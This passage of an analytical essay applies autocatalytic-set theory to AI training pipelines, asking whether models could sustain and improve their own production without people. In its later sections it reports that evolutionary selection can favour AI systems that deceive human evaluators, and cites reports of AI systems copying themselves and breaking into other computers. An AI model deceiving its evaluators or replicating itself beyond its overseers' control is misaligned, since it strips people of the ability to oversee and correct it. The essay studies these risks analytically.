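Outside catalysts are more revealing, because they do work that the loop's own products might have done. If people catalysed every step, the models would be ordinary manufactured goods. An outside catalyst matters less if something inside the set can replace it. Of the seven reactions, only drawing up the research plan has no such replacement, because people are its only catalyst.

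## The test applied to the pipeline

Nobody appears to have published a run of the maximal-RAF algorithm on an AI training pipeline. The analysis here applies it to the seven invented reactions in the table, so the results depend on how well those reactions represent a real pipeline. *Building Artificial Intelligence with Creative Agency and Self-hood* (2024) contains the nearest published judgement, that current AIs are not autocatalytic. But its networks describe minds, with knowledge and ideas as the products and outside stimuli, goals and drives as the catalysts. An AI system could lack such a network and still help to build its successor.

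The reactions make a research plan (1), training software (2), a model trained on human text (3), raw data (4), a judge (5), checked data (6), and a model trained on human text and checked data (7).

### With people in the food set

The food set contains human text, seed problems, compute, people and the execution checker. The algorithm first computes what the reactions can build from these five items, ignoring catalysts. Reactions 1, 2 and 4 need nothing else, so they add a plan, software and raw data. These let reactions 3, 5 and 6 add a model, a judge and checked data. Reaction 7 then has its reactants too, but its product is already in the set. The resulting set, called the closure, contains eleven items.

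The algorithm then finds that every reaction has a catalyst among the eleven items. It deletes nothing, so the maximal RAF is the whole pipeline.

The pipeline can also start from food. People write the plan and the software, the software trains a model, the model writes raw data, and so on. Each step has a working catalyst when it begins. The seven reactions are therefore also a constructively autocatalytic set (CAF).

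This result means very little, because reactions 1, 2 and 3 pass without the rest, and no AI catalyses any of them. People draw up a plan and write software, and the software trains a model on human text. Reaction 1 even passes by itself, as a trivial case, and so would a baker turning flour into bread. Huson and colleagues point out that every CAF contains a reaction that passes by itself, because the first reaction can't depend on the products of others.

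Looking for the smallest RAF set that makes a particular product is more informative. Huson and colleagues did this for amino acids in a metabolic network and found that the sets ranged from one reaction for methionine to 28 for tryptophan. In the pipeline, the smallest RAF set that makes a model consists of reactions 1 to 3 and has no AI catalyst. The smallest that makes checked data has five reactions (1 to 4 and 6) and needs a model, because nothing else in the table catalyses reaction 4.

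### Without people

The people-removed test deletes people from the food set, keeps everything they have already made, and runs the algorithm again. With the table as it stands, the pipeline disappears in three rounds:

| Round | Items the remaining reactions can build | Reactions deleted | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All six products | 1 | Only people catalyse it |
| 2 | Software, raw data, judge, checked data | 2, 3, 4, 7 | 3 and 7 have no plan; 2 and 4 have no model to catalyse them |
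| 3 | None | 5, 6 | No raw data |

Losing one catalyst at one step is enough to remove everything, although models or their products can catalyse the other six steps.

If models can also draw up research plans, the catalyst of reaction 1 becomes "people or a model". The whole pipeline then survives without people, because the reactions can still build all six products and every reaction still has a catalyst. It contains a small irreducible set, again reactions 1 to 3, in which a model now writes the plan and the software, and the software trains a model.

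This version could not have started without people. Reactions 1, 2 and 4 need a model as catalyst, and the others need something those three make, so no reaction can run first. Somebody has to add one working model to the food set as a seed, and then all seven reactions can run in order.

In a related test, Huson and colleagues call a RAF set strictly autocatalytic if every reaction has a catalyst that includes at least one product of the set. They looked for such a set among 6,039 metabolic reactions, with a food set of 68 items. The ordinary maximal RAF had 1,357 reactions, but there was no strictly autocatalytic RAF. One reason is that metabolism needs metals, which no reaction can make. A living system can therefore fail a strict test of autocatalysis.

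The two tests can give different results for a training pipeline. Suppose a model can write software or plans only when a person works with it. The pair "a person and a model" includes a product of the pipeline, so it passes Huson and colleagues' strict test, but it fails the people-removed test. Conversely, if the execution checker were the only catalyst for reaction 6, that reaction would fail the strict test because the checker is food, but it would pass the people-removed test.

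The result also depends on what people leave behind. A research plan is a document, and training a model doesn't use it up. If last year's plan stays in the food set, the algorithm still deletes reaction 1, but reactions 2 to 7 survive as long as a model can write the software alone. The pipeline could then go on making models of the existing kind without people, but it couldn't produce new designs if only people can plan them.

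The test also removes fewer people than its name suggests. Technicians, chip makers and power-station staff are implicitly included in "compute", which stays in the food set. A pass would mean that the pipeline could do without its researchers and engineers, but it would still need the people who supply its compute.

### Removing other inputs

The next table starts from the version without people in which models can plan, and shows which reactions remain when something else is also removed. The middle column assumes that a model trained on human text alone can plan and write software. The right-hand column assumes that planning and writing software require a more capable model, which only reaction 7 can make. The judge is a product of reaction 5, so removing it means deleting that reaction.

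| Removed | Any model can plan and write software | Only a model from reaction 7 can |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1–7 | 1–7 |
| Compute | None | None |
| Human text | None | None |
| Execution checker | 1–7 | 1–7 |
| Judge | 1–4, 6, 7 | 1–4, 6, 7 |
| Execution checker and judge | 1–4 | None |

Compute is a reactant in every reaction, so removing it eliminates all seven in the first round. Removing human text also eliminates all seven, but less directly. Reactions 1, 2, 3 and 7 lose a reactant, and the others then lose their catalysts or data. The table slightly overstates the dependence on text, because people could plan and write software without a large collection of it. If people were still present and only reactions 3 and 7 needed the text, planning and software writing would continue, but nobody could train a model.

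Removing the execution checker deletes nothing else, provided the judge is accurate enough to replace it. Checked data then require six reactions instead of five, because the pipeline has to make a judge first. Similarly, when Huson and colleagues took a complex molecule called SAM out of their food set, the smallest RAF set that made methionine grew from one reaction to twelve.

Without either verifier, reaction 6 has no catalyst and reaction 7 has no checked data. If reaction 3 already makes a model that can plan and write software, the first four reactions continue. Otherwise, the capable model disappears, followed by the plan and software that only it could make, and finally the basic model. Putting people back would restore reactions 1 to 4, but no model would be writing the software.

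Someone who wanted to halt the loop could also block a step instead of an input. Huson and colleagues define the set of reactions for which removing any one leaves no RAF set. If any model can plan and write software, this set contains only reactions 1 and 2. Blocking just one of the two training reactions doesn't halt the loop, because the other still makes a model. If only reaction 7 makes a capable model, the set grows to reactions 1, 2, 4, 6 and 7, so a loop that depends more on checked data can be halted at more steps.

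The network doesn't show how hard any of these removals would be. Human text, plans and software are files, so removing them means finding every copy. Compute is physical, and each training run needs more of it, so withholding it stops the next run even if all the files survive. Removing one verifier achieves nothing while another works. If only people may write new research plans, the old plans can still be used.

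A model that can't plan also differs from one that isn't allowed to, because the RAF conditions concern what an item can catalyse. If a company requires a person to approve every plan but its models could proceed without approval, people are a catalyst only while the company enforces that rule.

If production stops, existing models remain unchanged, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can still run them. The test ignores quantities, so halving compute would not change the table, although it could slow the real pipeline considerably.

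### Three real loops

| Loop | What it remakes | Main items from outside | People-removed test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play with a code executor | The weights of a model | Starting model, Python, training software | Passes |
| Agent that rewrites its code | The software around a model | Fixed model, first agent, benchmark, search program | Passes |
| A company's whole process | Models, software, data and judges | Text, chips, people | Fails, on current evidence |

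We can write Absolute Zero, an example of self-play with an executor, as three reactions. Earlier tasks become new tasks, tasks become scored answers, and a model and scored answers become an updated model. The model and Python jointly catalyse the first two reactions, and the training software catalyses the third. The old model is a reactant in the third because it supplies nearly all the content of the new one.

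Zhao and colleagues designed this loop to run without human intervention, so removing people eliminates no reactions. It is also a real loop, since each updated model writes the next tasks. But it passes the test only if the food set includes the starting model. Without that model, the update has no reactant, and the other two reactions lose their catalyst.

The introduction to *CatReNet*, a program for analysing such networks, calls what remains a pseudo-RAF, a set in which every reactant and catalyst is food or a product of the set, but some reactants may be missing when a reaction first needs them. Steel and colleagues explain that a system can sustain itself once it exists and still be unable to form from its food. This describes self-play well, because self-play can only revise a model that already exists.

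The Darwin Gödel Machine has the same structure, with code in place of weights. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) defines self-improvement as changing the agent's own components, a definition that excludes the search process that runs the archive of agents. The agent's code and the fixed model together catalyse the writing of new agent code, and people don't choose the changes. The loop therefore passes the test if the first agent, the model and the search program count as food.

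This makes the agent's code autocatalytic, but not the model, because no reaction in the loop produces the model. The slowdown when only the first agent made changes is good evidence that later agents act as catalysts for their successors. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes related systems. Gödel Agent changes parts of its own program while it runs, and Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its tools while it works on a software problem. The same conclusion applies to any such agent whose model stays fixed.

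A company's whole process is the only one of the three that makes models from raw text, and the only one that fails the test. At Anthropic, people still choose the research, and they direct and review Claude's coding. METR found that AI could not yet contribute much on its own to the most important parts of training. On this evidence, people are a necessary catalyst of reaction 1, either alone or together with a model, and probably of parts of reaction 2.

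Chen and colleagues found much the same in the research literature. In nearly all of the 1,250 papers they surveyed, an automatic signal scores each improvement, but people audit the results and decide what to deploy. Chen and colleagues also divide the choice of research directions into two problems: judging whether a direction is good, which better verifiers could help with, and deciding what deserves evaluation in the first place, which no verifier can settle. Adding "or a model" to reaction 1 would require evidence that models can do both.

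Changing one or two entries in the catalyst column would reverse the company verdict. A developer whose models could do 99 per cent of the planning would still fail the test if the last 1 per cent were essential, as with the lunar factory's missing parts.

In all three verdicts, an updated model or agent counts as the same type as its predecessor. If every successor is instead a new type, self-play becomes a sequence of models and the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive becomes a branching tree of agents. Both still pass the test because their first member is in the food set, but neither contains a loop.

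For the company, we can simplify each generation to one reaction that turns text and compute into the next model, with the previous model as the catalyst. Steel and Hordijk proved that when every reactant is food, as here, a RAF set exists only if the catalysis contains a cycle. For the theorem to work, they draw a loop from a reaction to itself whenever food catalyses it, and they stress that this is a formality. In a line of ever-new models, the only cycle is the formal loop at the first, human-made model.

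Removing people removes that loop, so the company fails the test however much of the work its models do. Adding an existing model to the food set restores a formal loop, and the company passes if its models can do every later step. But it would pass only as a chain of models that started with one supplied from outside. Counting successors as new types therefore makes collective autocatalysis impossible by definition, unless someone retrains an old model. That definition is defensible, but we can't use it to determine whether a pipeline can replace its own models.

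### What a net gain would mean

A RAF set shows which types of item are available, but not whether the reactions make more of them. Blokhuis, Lacoste and Nghe (2020), in *Universal motifs and the diversity of autocatalytic systems*, give a definition of autocatalysis that does require a gain. It starts from the difference between these two reactions:

- A + E → B + E
- A + B → 2B

Both reactions turn A into B with the help of a catalyst. Only the second is autocatalytic, because it increases the amount of its catalyst, B, while the first leaves the amount of E unchanged.

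For a larger network, we choose some of the items as members and some of the reactions. The selection is stoichiometrically autocatalytic if it meets two conditions:

1. Every chosen reaction has at least one member among its reactants and at least one among its products, with a catalyst counting as both.
2. Some combination of the chosen reactions leaves more of every member than there was before.

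This definition separates cases that the RAF conditions treat alike. The human-only pipeline, meaning reactions 1 to 3 with people as the only planners and programmers, is a RAF set but isn't stoichiometrically autocatalytic. People, text and compute can't be members, since none of the reactions makes more of them. Reactions 1 and 2 therefore have no member among their reactants, so both fail the first condition. Reaction 3 makes a model but no more software or plans.

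If a model writes the software, the set containing "model" and "software" passes the test, because one round of software writing and one of training add one of each. The data loop also passes, even on the pessimistic assumption that each batch of data disappears when someone uses it. If reaction 4 runs three times, reaction 6 twice and reaction 7 once, the pipeline makes three raw batches and uses two, makes two checked batches and uses one, and makes one model. The net gain is one raw batch, one checked batch and one model.

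Both loops gain members even if people write every research plan. A pipeline can therefore be autocatalytic in the stoichiometric sense, because its products feed their own production, and still fail the people-removed test, because it depends on one outside catalyst. Under the grouped labels, AI development already meets the stoichiometric definition.

Golnik, Gatter and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging two theoretical frameworks of autocatalysis*, connect the two approaches by proving that any RAF set that isn't entirely a CAF is stoichiometrically autocatalytic. Their proof first sets aside every reaction that can start in order from the food. Each remaining reaction needs something that another remaining reaction makes. Because the number of reactions is finite, tracing these needs back from one reaction to the next eventually leads to a reaction already visited, which closes a loop. Running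 some reactions in the loop faster than others then leaves a surplus of every member.

In the version without people where models can plan, nothing can start from food, so the theorem applies to the whole pipeline. One loop runs from training to software to a model and back to training.

Golnik and colleagues also give an example of a CAF that fails the stoichiometric definition. One item forms from food and catalyses the formation of a second item, which catalyses nothing. A line of models in which every successor is a new type has the same structure, so it also fails the definition, however long it grows.

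Even an irreducible RAF set can contain several of these gaining loops. Reactions 1 to 3, with a model as planner and programmer, contain one loop through the software and another through the plan. In random polymer networks, Golnik and colleagues found up to 5,000 minimal loops in a single irreducible RAF set of about 50 reactions. The number of loops is therefore a poor measure of how autocatalytic a pipeline is.

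In chemistry, a net gain is hard to achieve because matter is conserved. Blokhuis and colleagues show that their second condition holds exactly when no weighted total of the members stays constant through all the reactions. Files have no such total, because one command can turn a model into two identical models, using some storage and a little electricity. If A is empty storage and B is the model, copying has the form A + B → 2B.

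But if every copy counts as a gain, all computer files are autocatalytic, including holiday photographs, and the test can't identify anything specific to AI.

If we count only running copies, something like conservation applies again. Each running copy occupies chips, and the total number of chips, busy and idle, stays the same until someone installs more. The number of running copies can grow only until the idle chips run out. After that, any increase mostly reflects added chips, which come from outside.

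A third option is to count only training runs that produce new weights. Each successful run adds a model without using up the old one, so there is a gain whenever the loop closes. This is the most sensible count for the pipeline, but it makes the second condition easy to meet. It is harder to establish whether the new model can do its predecessor's jobs, and stoichiometry can't determine that.

A possible gain also doesn't guarantee growth. Ravoni (2020), in *Long-term behaviours of Autocatalytic sets*, notes that the structure of a RAF set doesn't ensure that the amounts of its members increase or stay stable. *Autocatalytic cores in the diluted regime* similarly distinguishes a positive balance in theory from a system that actually grows exponentially from a very small amount.

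Blokhuis and colleagues calculate how often a chemical loop dies out before it gets going. Suppose a molecule must pass through a cycle of steps to become two, and may break down at any step. If *p* is its chance of completing the cycle, its line of descendants is certain to die out when *p* is a half or less, and otherwise dies out with probability 1/*p* − 1. With six steps that each succeed 90 per cent of the time, *p* is 0.53 and the chance of extinction is 88 per cent.

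The ease of copying a model matters much more here than it did for the net gain. A failed training run leaves the old model intact on a disk, so the developer loses compute and time but can try again with the same model. A molecule that breaks down halfway round a chemical cycle is lost. A self-training loop can therefore continue at a failure rate that would stop a chemical one, as long as somebody keeps supplying the compute.

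## Whether such a loop maintains itself or evolves

Montévil and Mossio (2015), in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, point out that an enzyme survives each reaction it catalyses but disintegrates over longer periods, so the cell must repair or replace it. If production stops, the enzymes disappear and the cell dies. Collective autocatalysis matters in biology largely for this reason.

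One objection to calling the loop autocatalytic in any interesting sense is that its products don't need remaking. A model's weights are a file, and neither use nor age changes them. A developer that stopped all training today would still have its models, programs and datasets next year, and could resume training then.

### Decay and obsolescence

The disks that hold the weights eventually fail, so technicians and backup programs copy the files to new ones, which preserves the model without any training. Chips wear out too, but no training loop makes chips. The parts of an AI pipeline that decay are mostly ones the loop doesn't produce.

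The usual reply is that models become outdated. The training data of a model trained in 2024 contains nothing from 2026, and the model may write code for old versions of software libraries. Customers leave for rivals' better models, and the developer withdraws the old one. A company that never trained a replacement would soon have little to sell.

One way to test this reply is to ask what happens if nobody does anything. An enzyme breaks down, but a model stays as it was until the developer decides to withdraw it, and the developer can reverse that decision as long as it keeps the file. The loss of usefulness is harder to dismiss because it happens whether or not anyone chooses it, but it is caused by a change in the model's surroundings. If the developer also kept the old libraries and training text, the old model would write training software for that pipeline as well as it ever did. Obsolescence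 is therefore more like a species losing ground to a competitor than like an enzyme breaking down.

The RAF conditions don't mention decay, so none of this changes which pipelines meet them, but it does change the consequences of failure. A cell dies if its autocatalytic set stops working, while a developer whose loop stops still has a stock of working models.

### Closure of constraints

Montévil and Mossio propose a more demanding account of how organisms maintain themselves. They define a constraint as something that affects how a process goes but stays unchanged while the process runs. Blood vessels constrain the flow of oxygen, and an enzyme constrains the reaction it speeds up. One constraint depends on another if the second acts on a process that makes or repairs the first.

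A set of constraints has closure if every member depends directly on another member, every member helps to produce or maintain another, and the set doesn't split into two separate closed sets. A system with closure therefore produces the constraints that keep its own processes going.

For example, a ribosome reads a strand of messenger RNA to build an enzyme, and the process uses up neither the ribosome nor the strand. The enzyme depends on both. If the enzyme is RNA polymerase, which builds the cell's RNA, including messenger RNA and the RNA in ribosomes, then the ribosome and the messenger RNA also depend on the enzyme. The water cycle is also circular, but it doesn't qualify, because clouds become rain and rivers become sea without any of them acting as a constraint on the making of another.

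This is stricter than catalytic closure, which accepts catalysts from the food set, but it still allows help from outside. Montévil and Mossio draw an example with five constraints, in which only three form the closed set and one of the other two supports it from outside.

A model and its training software might meet the literal definition. The software shapes the training run that produces a model, the model shapes the writing of the next software, and neither is used up. They qualify only if successive models count as the same type. Mossio and Bich (2017), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, judged it highly unlikely that anything outside biology has closure of constraints. Montévil and Mossio add an intuitive contrast with living things, noting that a computer's parts don't disintegrate when someone takes it apart.

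Even if the model and the software form a closed set, the set is small. It leaves out the hardware, which AI has helped to improve but doesn't build, and most of the operating rules, such as the chips' instruction sets, the operating system and the formula that sets the model's reward during training. Zhang and colleagues note that copying a file looks like self-reproduction only if we ignore the operating system that carries out the command. Models could take over many of these rules, since most of them are software.

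The reasons the loop continues also lie outside it. A bacterium metabolises without anyone deciding that it should, and dies if it stops. A company trains its next model because it expects customers or investors to pay for it. Some models have reasoned about how training might change their goals, but that is very different from deciding that there should be another training run.

### Kauffman's own argument about goals

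Kauffman, who proposed collective autocatalysis, also argues with Roli and Jaeger in *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022) that AI systems can't have goals of their own. In their account, an organism has needs because it must keep rebuilding itself, which it does through closure of constraints. It also controls its own boundary, such as a cell membrane, so it can respond to its surroundings according to what is good or bad for it. They count this as choosing between goals, even in a bacterium, and say it doesn't require consciousness. An algorithm has nothing to maintain, so in their view nothing is good or bad for it.

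The argument then moves from goals to intelligence. An object's possible uses depend on the user's goals, and nobody can list all those uses in advance. An engine block can drive a car, hold down papers or crack coconuts, and you can't deduce one of these uses from another. Roli and colleagues argue that an algorithm can only recombine the categories its designers built in, explicitly or not. They conclude that general intelligence is impossible for any system equivalent to a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. They think the same limit explains why simulated evolution, in programs such as Tierra and Avida, always stalls at some level of complexity.

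They also consider the objection that AI systems might one day replace the engineers who design them. They have some sympathy with it because they think the future is open, but they hold that the limit applies to anything built within the current algorithmic approach. Another objection is that deep learning finds patterns nobody specified. They answer that designers still choose the function that training maximises.

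The claim about intelligence looks weaker now than when it was made. Roli and colleagues gave mathematics as an example of insight that no algorithm could supply, quoting Andrew Wiles on stumbling through one dark room after another. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes OpenAI's announcement in September 2026 that a system of about 10,000 agents had produced a proposed resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems. The agents took about 88 hours to reach their proof that a fluid's motion can break down in finite time under a smooth outside force, and another 17 to write and check it in Lean. Roli and colleagues could reply that the proof was always deducible from the axioms, but that is also true of every proof a person finds.

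The claim about goals is harder to test. Roli and colleagues wrote that an AI system's actions don't come from the history of its internal organisation. In a forum discussion, *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World*, a commenter replies that a language model's weights are exactly such a history. That is a fair answer to the claim that inputs alone determine what a model does, but it doesn't show that the model needs anything.

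Vieira and Gabora, in *Autocatalytic Constraint Closure as an Organizational Principle for Machine Consciousness* (2026), disagree with Roli and colleagues about what is possible in principle. They define the necessary organisation without reference to what a system is made of, so a computer could have it. They apply RAF theory to the representations inside a model instead of the pipeline that trains it, and suggest that a language model forms a temporary RAF set while it works on a prompt. But they agree that current systems serve "a user rather than a self", and that these sets dissolve when the task changes. They propose building systems that notice inconsistencies in their own representations and write their own prompts. Their experiments are toy simulations offered only as illustrations, so the evidence is thin so far.

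Jaeger hasn't changed his position. In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, Jaeger (2023) repeats that living systems can set their own goals because they manufacture themselves. In an interview for Brain Inspired, *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (2026), he draws the dividing line at the ability to judge which problems are worth solving. This is also roughly the part of AI research that people still do themselves, although that may change.

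A training loop doesn't need goals to be autocatalytic, since Kauffman's molecules A and B have none. It doesn't strictly need them to keep running either, because a scheduled program could start a new training run every month. But people would still have to write the schedule and pay for the chips, so the argument about goals is best read as an explanation of why the loop depends on people for its direction.

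### Can autocatalytic sets evolve?

A set may sustain itself without ever improving. Kauffman's critics made this point about the origin of life. In 2010, Vera Vasas, Eörs Szathmáry and Mauro Santos reported that the autocatalytic networks they studied evolved poorly, because the networks passed on their composition too inaccurately for selection to preserve the better ones.

Ravoni describes later work that found more favourable conditions. A large RAF set often contains several smaller ones, and selection could act on these. Simulations somewhat support this idea, at least when the sets are enclosed in compartments.

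In an invented example, some droplets contain RAF set 1, some set 2, and some both. When a droplet splits, each daughter usually inherits its parent's sets, so droplets with a useful combination leave more descendants like themselves. A daughter fails to inherit a set if it gets no copies of a molecule crucial to that set. If the parent has ten copies and each goes to either daughter at random, a given daughter gets none about once in 1,000 splits. With only two copies, it gets none one time in four.

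These conditions aren't guaranteed, so a set can pass the RAF test and still be unable to evolve.

AI models have no such trouble with inheritance, because their files can be copied exactly. But exact copies don't vary, so selection has no differences to act on. *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (2026) argues that forms of selection are routine in AI but that heritable variation is not naturally present, because a single large model can't produce variants of itself. This is true of a model on its own but less true of a pipeline, since a developer can train several candidates on different data, and the Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of different agents.

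The mathematics shows why variation matters so much. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, begins with a classic result by the biologist Ronald Fisher. If offspring are exact copies of their parents, the rise in average fitness in one generation is

variance of fitness / average fitness,

where fitness is the rate of reproduction. Suppose half of a population has fitness 1 and the other half has fitness 3. The average is 2 and the variance is 1, so the average should rise by 0.5. It does, because the fitter half makes up three-quarters of the next generation, which brings the average to 2.5. If every member has fitness 2, the variance is zero, and the population can persist forever without improving.

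When offspring differ from their parents, the formula gains a second term for the average difference. In biology this term is usually negative, because most mutations are harmful. A model that designs its successor could make the term large, whether positive or negative.

In Harris's model, each AI program designs its own descendants, while people decide how much compute each program gets. If every program has only one possible successor, people have nothing to choose between, and fitness can fall with each generation. Harris finds that fitness converges on the highest value the programs can reach if it has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy of itself, which starts a line of descendants just like it.

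A developer can easily satisfy the second assumption by keeping the old model when the new one is worse. Models' durability, which makes a training loop so unlike a metabolism, therefore helps the loop evolve.

### How fast selection works

Lo and Zhao compare three ways for a population to adapt after its environment changes. In their model, the environment is in one of two states in each generation, and an individual that picks the wrong action for that state leaves no offspring. If the first state occurs with probability *p*, a lineage does best when a share *p* of its members pick the action that suits that state. A lineage in which the share is *f* instead loses

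*p* ln(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*))

from its growth rate in each generation.

With *p* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.5, the loss is 0.19, which makes typical growth about 18 per cent slower. If evolution is purely Darwinian, the population adapts only as better lineages outgrow worse ones. A lineage with the ideal behaviour that started as one-millionth of the population would typically need about 72 generations to match the rest in size.

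The second way is Lamarckian. Individuals learn and their offspring inherit what they learned, so the population doesn't have to wait for a rare lineage to spread. In the third, which Lo and Zhao call agent-directed, each individual also generates several variants of itself and keeps the best. When learning is effective enough, this is the fastest of the three. Each additional variant helps less, though. For the easiest problems, the gain in speed grows with the logarithm of the number of variants, so going from 100 to 1,000 adds about as much speed as going from 10 to 100. For harder problems, the gain approaches a ceiling.

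All of this assumes that the individuals measure the right thing. If they measure the wrong thing, more search leads the population to the wrong behaviour sooner, while its measured performance keeps rising. Real outcomes can eventually correct the error by slowing the growth of badly adapted lineages, but Lo and Zhao warn that this may take a long time.

### Who selects among models

At present, people decide which models to develop further and which to run. The philosopher Maarten Boudry argues in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) that selection alone won't make AI systems selfish or dangerous, because the outcome depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. *The Selfish Machine*, which Boudry wrote with Simon Friederich, compares AI development to domestication, in which people use foresight to breed for traits such as obedience. It concludes that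 even a ruthless market might not favour selfish systems, but that AI systems reproducing without human supervision could be a grave danger.

In 2010 Szathmáry found that autocatalytic networks evolve poorly, but he now worries that AI will evolve too well. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) accept the distinction between breeding and uncontrolled evolution but don't trust breeding to stay safe. Breeders of complex AI systems can judge them only by their behaviour, and tests of behaviour miss rare failures. Suppose a model fails disastrously once in 10,000 tasks. It has a 90 per cent chance of passing 1,000 tests without a failure, but it will fail about 100 times in its first million uses.

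Breeders can also unknowingly select for the wrong trait, and models can pass on traits through data that look unrelated to those traits. Harris shows that if deceiving human evaluators adds to an AI's fitness on top of its real ability, evolution favours both deception and ability. Harris suggests basing reproduction on a well-defined computational task instead of human judgement. That would remove one opportunity for deception, but if an objective score measures the wrong thing, Lo and Zhao's result applies to it as much as to a human score.

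Müller and colleagues cite reports that AI systems have copied themselves without explicit instructions, and have broken into other computers to do so, as evidence that uncontrolled evolution may not be far off. They acknowledge that this copying isn't yet a consequence of evolution. A copied model has the same weights as the original, so selection has little to act on in a population of copies until something changes the copies. The population would also need a continuing supply of chips that belong to someone else. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry works, the group's main recommendation is that people should keep complete, centralised control over the reproduction of AI systems.

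Boudry's description fits current practice better, because people still control the compute. But they already have less control than breeders do. In the Darwin Gödel Machine and AIDE², software selects which variants to keep, and people only set the criteria.

### What the "self" refers to

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (November 2026), Salvaggio asks what the "self" in "self-improvement" is, and compares a closed loop to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker and soon produces only noise. AI agents are usually instances of the same trained model, so without varied input they converge on the same ideas.

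Salvaggio's main evidence is a study in which AI agents worked on research questions taken from unpublished papers, and the researchers who wrote those papers graded the results. The agents could build the software for the experiments, but they were bad at choosing hypotheses and didn't start over when an approach had clearly failed. This fits Anthropic's finding that its models rarely improved on researchers' good decisions. The comparison with a microphone is less convincing, because a training loop, unlike a microphone and loudspeaker, can discard bad outputs. OpenAI's 10,000 agents also explored different approaches to the Navier–Stokes problem and built on one another's findings.

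The "self" here could be a model's weights, the software around the model, or a company's whole process, including the staff.

Montévil and Mossio offer a way to choose. They define the system as the constraints that maintain one another, and everything else as its environment. By that definition, the model and its training software could be inside the system, while the chips and the researchers are outside. Sales of the model may pay the researchers' salaries, but that wouldn't bring the researchers inside. Montévil and Mossio consider a group of people in which some hunt and others cook. The hunters and cooks depend on one another, but too indirectly to count as a single closed system.

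Zhang and colleagues address a related question by drawing on the work of the mathematician John von Neumann. In the 1940s, he worked out that a machine needs a working body and a stored description of that body to build a copy of itself. He also thought that machines could build only simpler machines until they reached a critical level of complexity, above which they could build equally or more complex ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that self-improving AI has a similar threshold, which a system crosses when it can obtain and use an adequate description of whatever it is improving. They find no evidence that current language models have access to such a description of themselves.

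A pipeline is closer to von Neumann's design than a model is. Its code, data and weights are stored as files, and an agent can edit the training code without understanding what each weight does. The pipeline is also the better candidate for the "self". A model that helps train its successor doesn't improve, because its own weights don't change.

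## When feedback speeds up AI progress and when it dies out

A self-training loop that replaces its models with better ones could improve them at an increasing, steady, or decreasing rate. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued for the first outcome. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

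Whether feedback speeds up AI progress depends on how large each gain is relative to the one before. Suppose a model that is 10 per cent better than its predecessor designs a successor that is 5 per cent better again, and each later gain is half the one before. The improvements never stop, but together they come to only about 21 per cent. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, therefore treats the size of the returns as the main open question.

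### Hanson's tool firm

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints a 2008 blog post in which Hanson, an economist, imagined a firm called UberTool. The firm owns tools that help to improve one another in a loop, so that A helps to improve B, B helps C, C helps D, and D helps A. UberTool keeps the improvements to itself and uses the better tools to make still better ones. It plans to emerge only when its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

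UberTool's cycle is structured like a cycle of catalysts. Hanson thought such cycles are common and contribute to growth. When they are short and strong, a set of tools can improve very quickly for a while, but these "storms" of improvement usually die out. By Hanson's count, at most three in human history substantially changed the world economy's growth rate.

The closest real case was Douglas Engelbart's team. In 1962 he proposed that a team should build computer tools to help it build better ones. By 1968 the team was demonstrating the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. The tools don't seem to have made the team radically more productive, even at improving tools. Hanson attributed this to the thousands of small insights that a good tool needs, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky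 put more weight on how quickly a team's output becomes an input to its own work. The loss of funding makes it hard to tell how far the loop would have gone.

### Why catalytic closure doesn't determine speed

The RAF conditions require each reaction to have a catalyst, but they don't specify how fast it must run. Hordijk and Steel showed how much speed can matter by letting the products in their simulation break apart again. When the products broke down slowly, the two reactions that catalysed each other maintained far more product than the two uncatalysed ones. With faster breakdown this advantage disappeared, although the pair was still a RAF set.

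*Autocatalytic sets in a partitioned biochemical network* (Smith et al., 2013) adds that a RAF set may not last if one reaction makes a needed ingredient too slowly or another uses it up too fast. The paper proves that deciding whether a network contains a RAF set that is viable at given reaction rates is NP-complete, whereas testing for a RAF set without considering rates is fast.

Steel and Hordijk propose a simpler measure, in which a RAF set is as fast as its slowest reaction when each reaction uses its best available catalyst. In their example, three reactions together have a speed of 1, but two of them form a RAF set with a speed of 2. Similarly, if a model can write training software in an hour but people need a month to draw up the research plan, planning limits the speed of the whole loop.

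A loop can also run quickly without accelerating. If every new model takes a month to build and is one point better than the last, progress is steady. Progress accelerates only if the improvements increase the rate of later improvement.

### The elasticity condition

Cunningham and colleagues work out when this happens. They define self-sustaining acceleration as AI progress that speeds up while outside inputs, such as labour and compute, stay constant. Their main variable is algorithmic efficiency, *A*, which doubles when better methods reach the same capability with half the training compute. Progress, *P*, is the amount that *A* rises in a year.

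The derivation uses elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a one per cent change in one input. There are two routes from *A* back to *P*:

- Directly. Earlier discoveries can make the next one easier or harder to find. Call this elasticity *e*₁.
- Through the models. Better methods raise the models' capability, with elasticity *e*₂, and more capable models contribute more to research, with elasticity *e*₃.

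On the second route, a 1 per cent rise in *A* raises capability by *e*₂ per cent, which raises progress by *e*₂ × *e*₃ per cent. The elasticities along a loop therefore multiply. Both routes affect the same *P*, so their effects add:

*E* = *e*₁ + *e*₂*e*₃.

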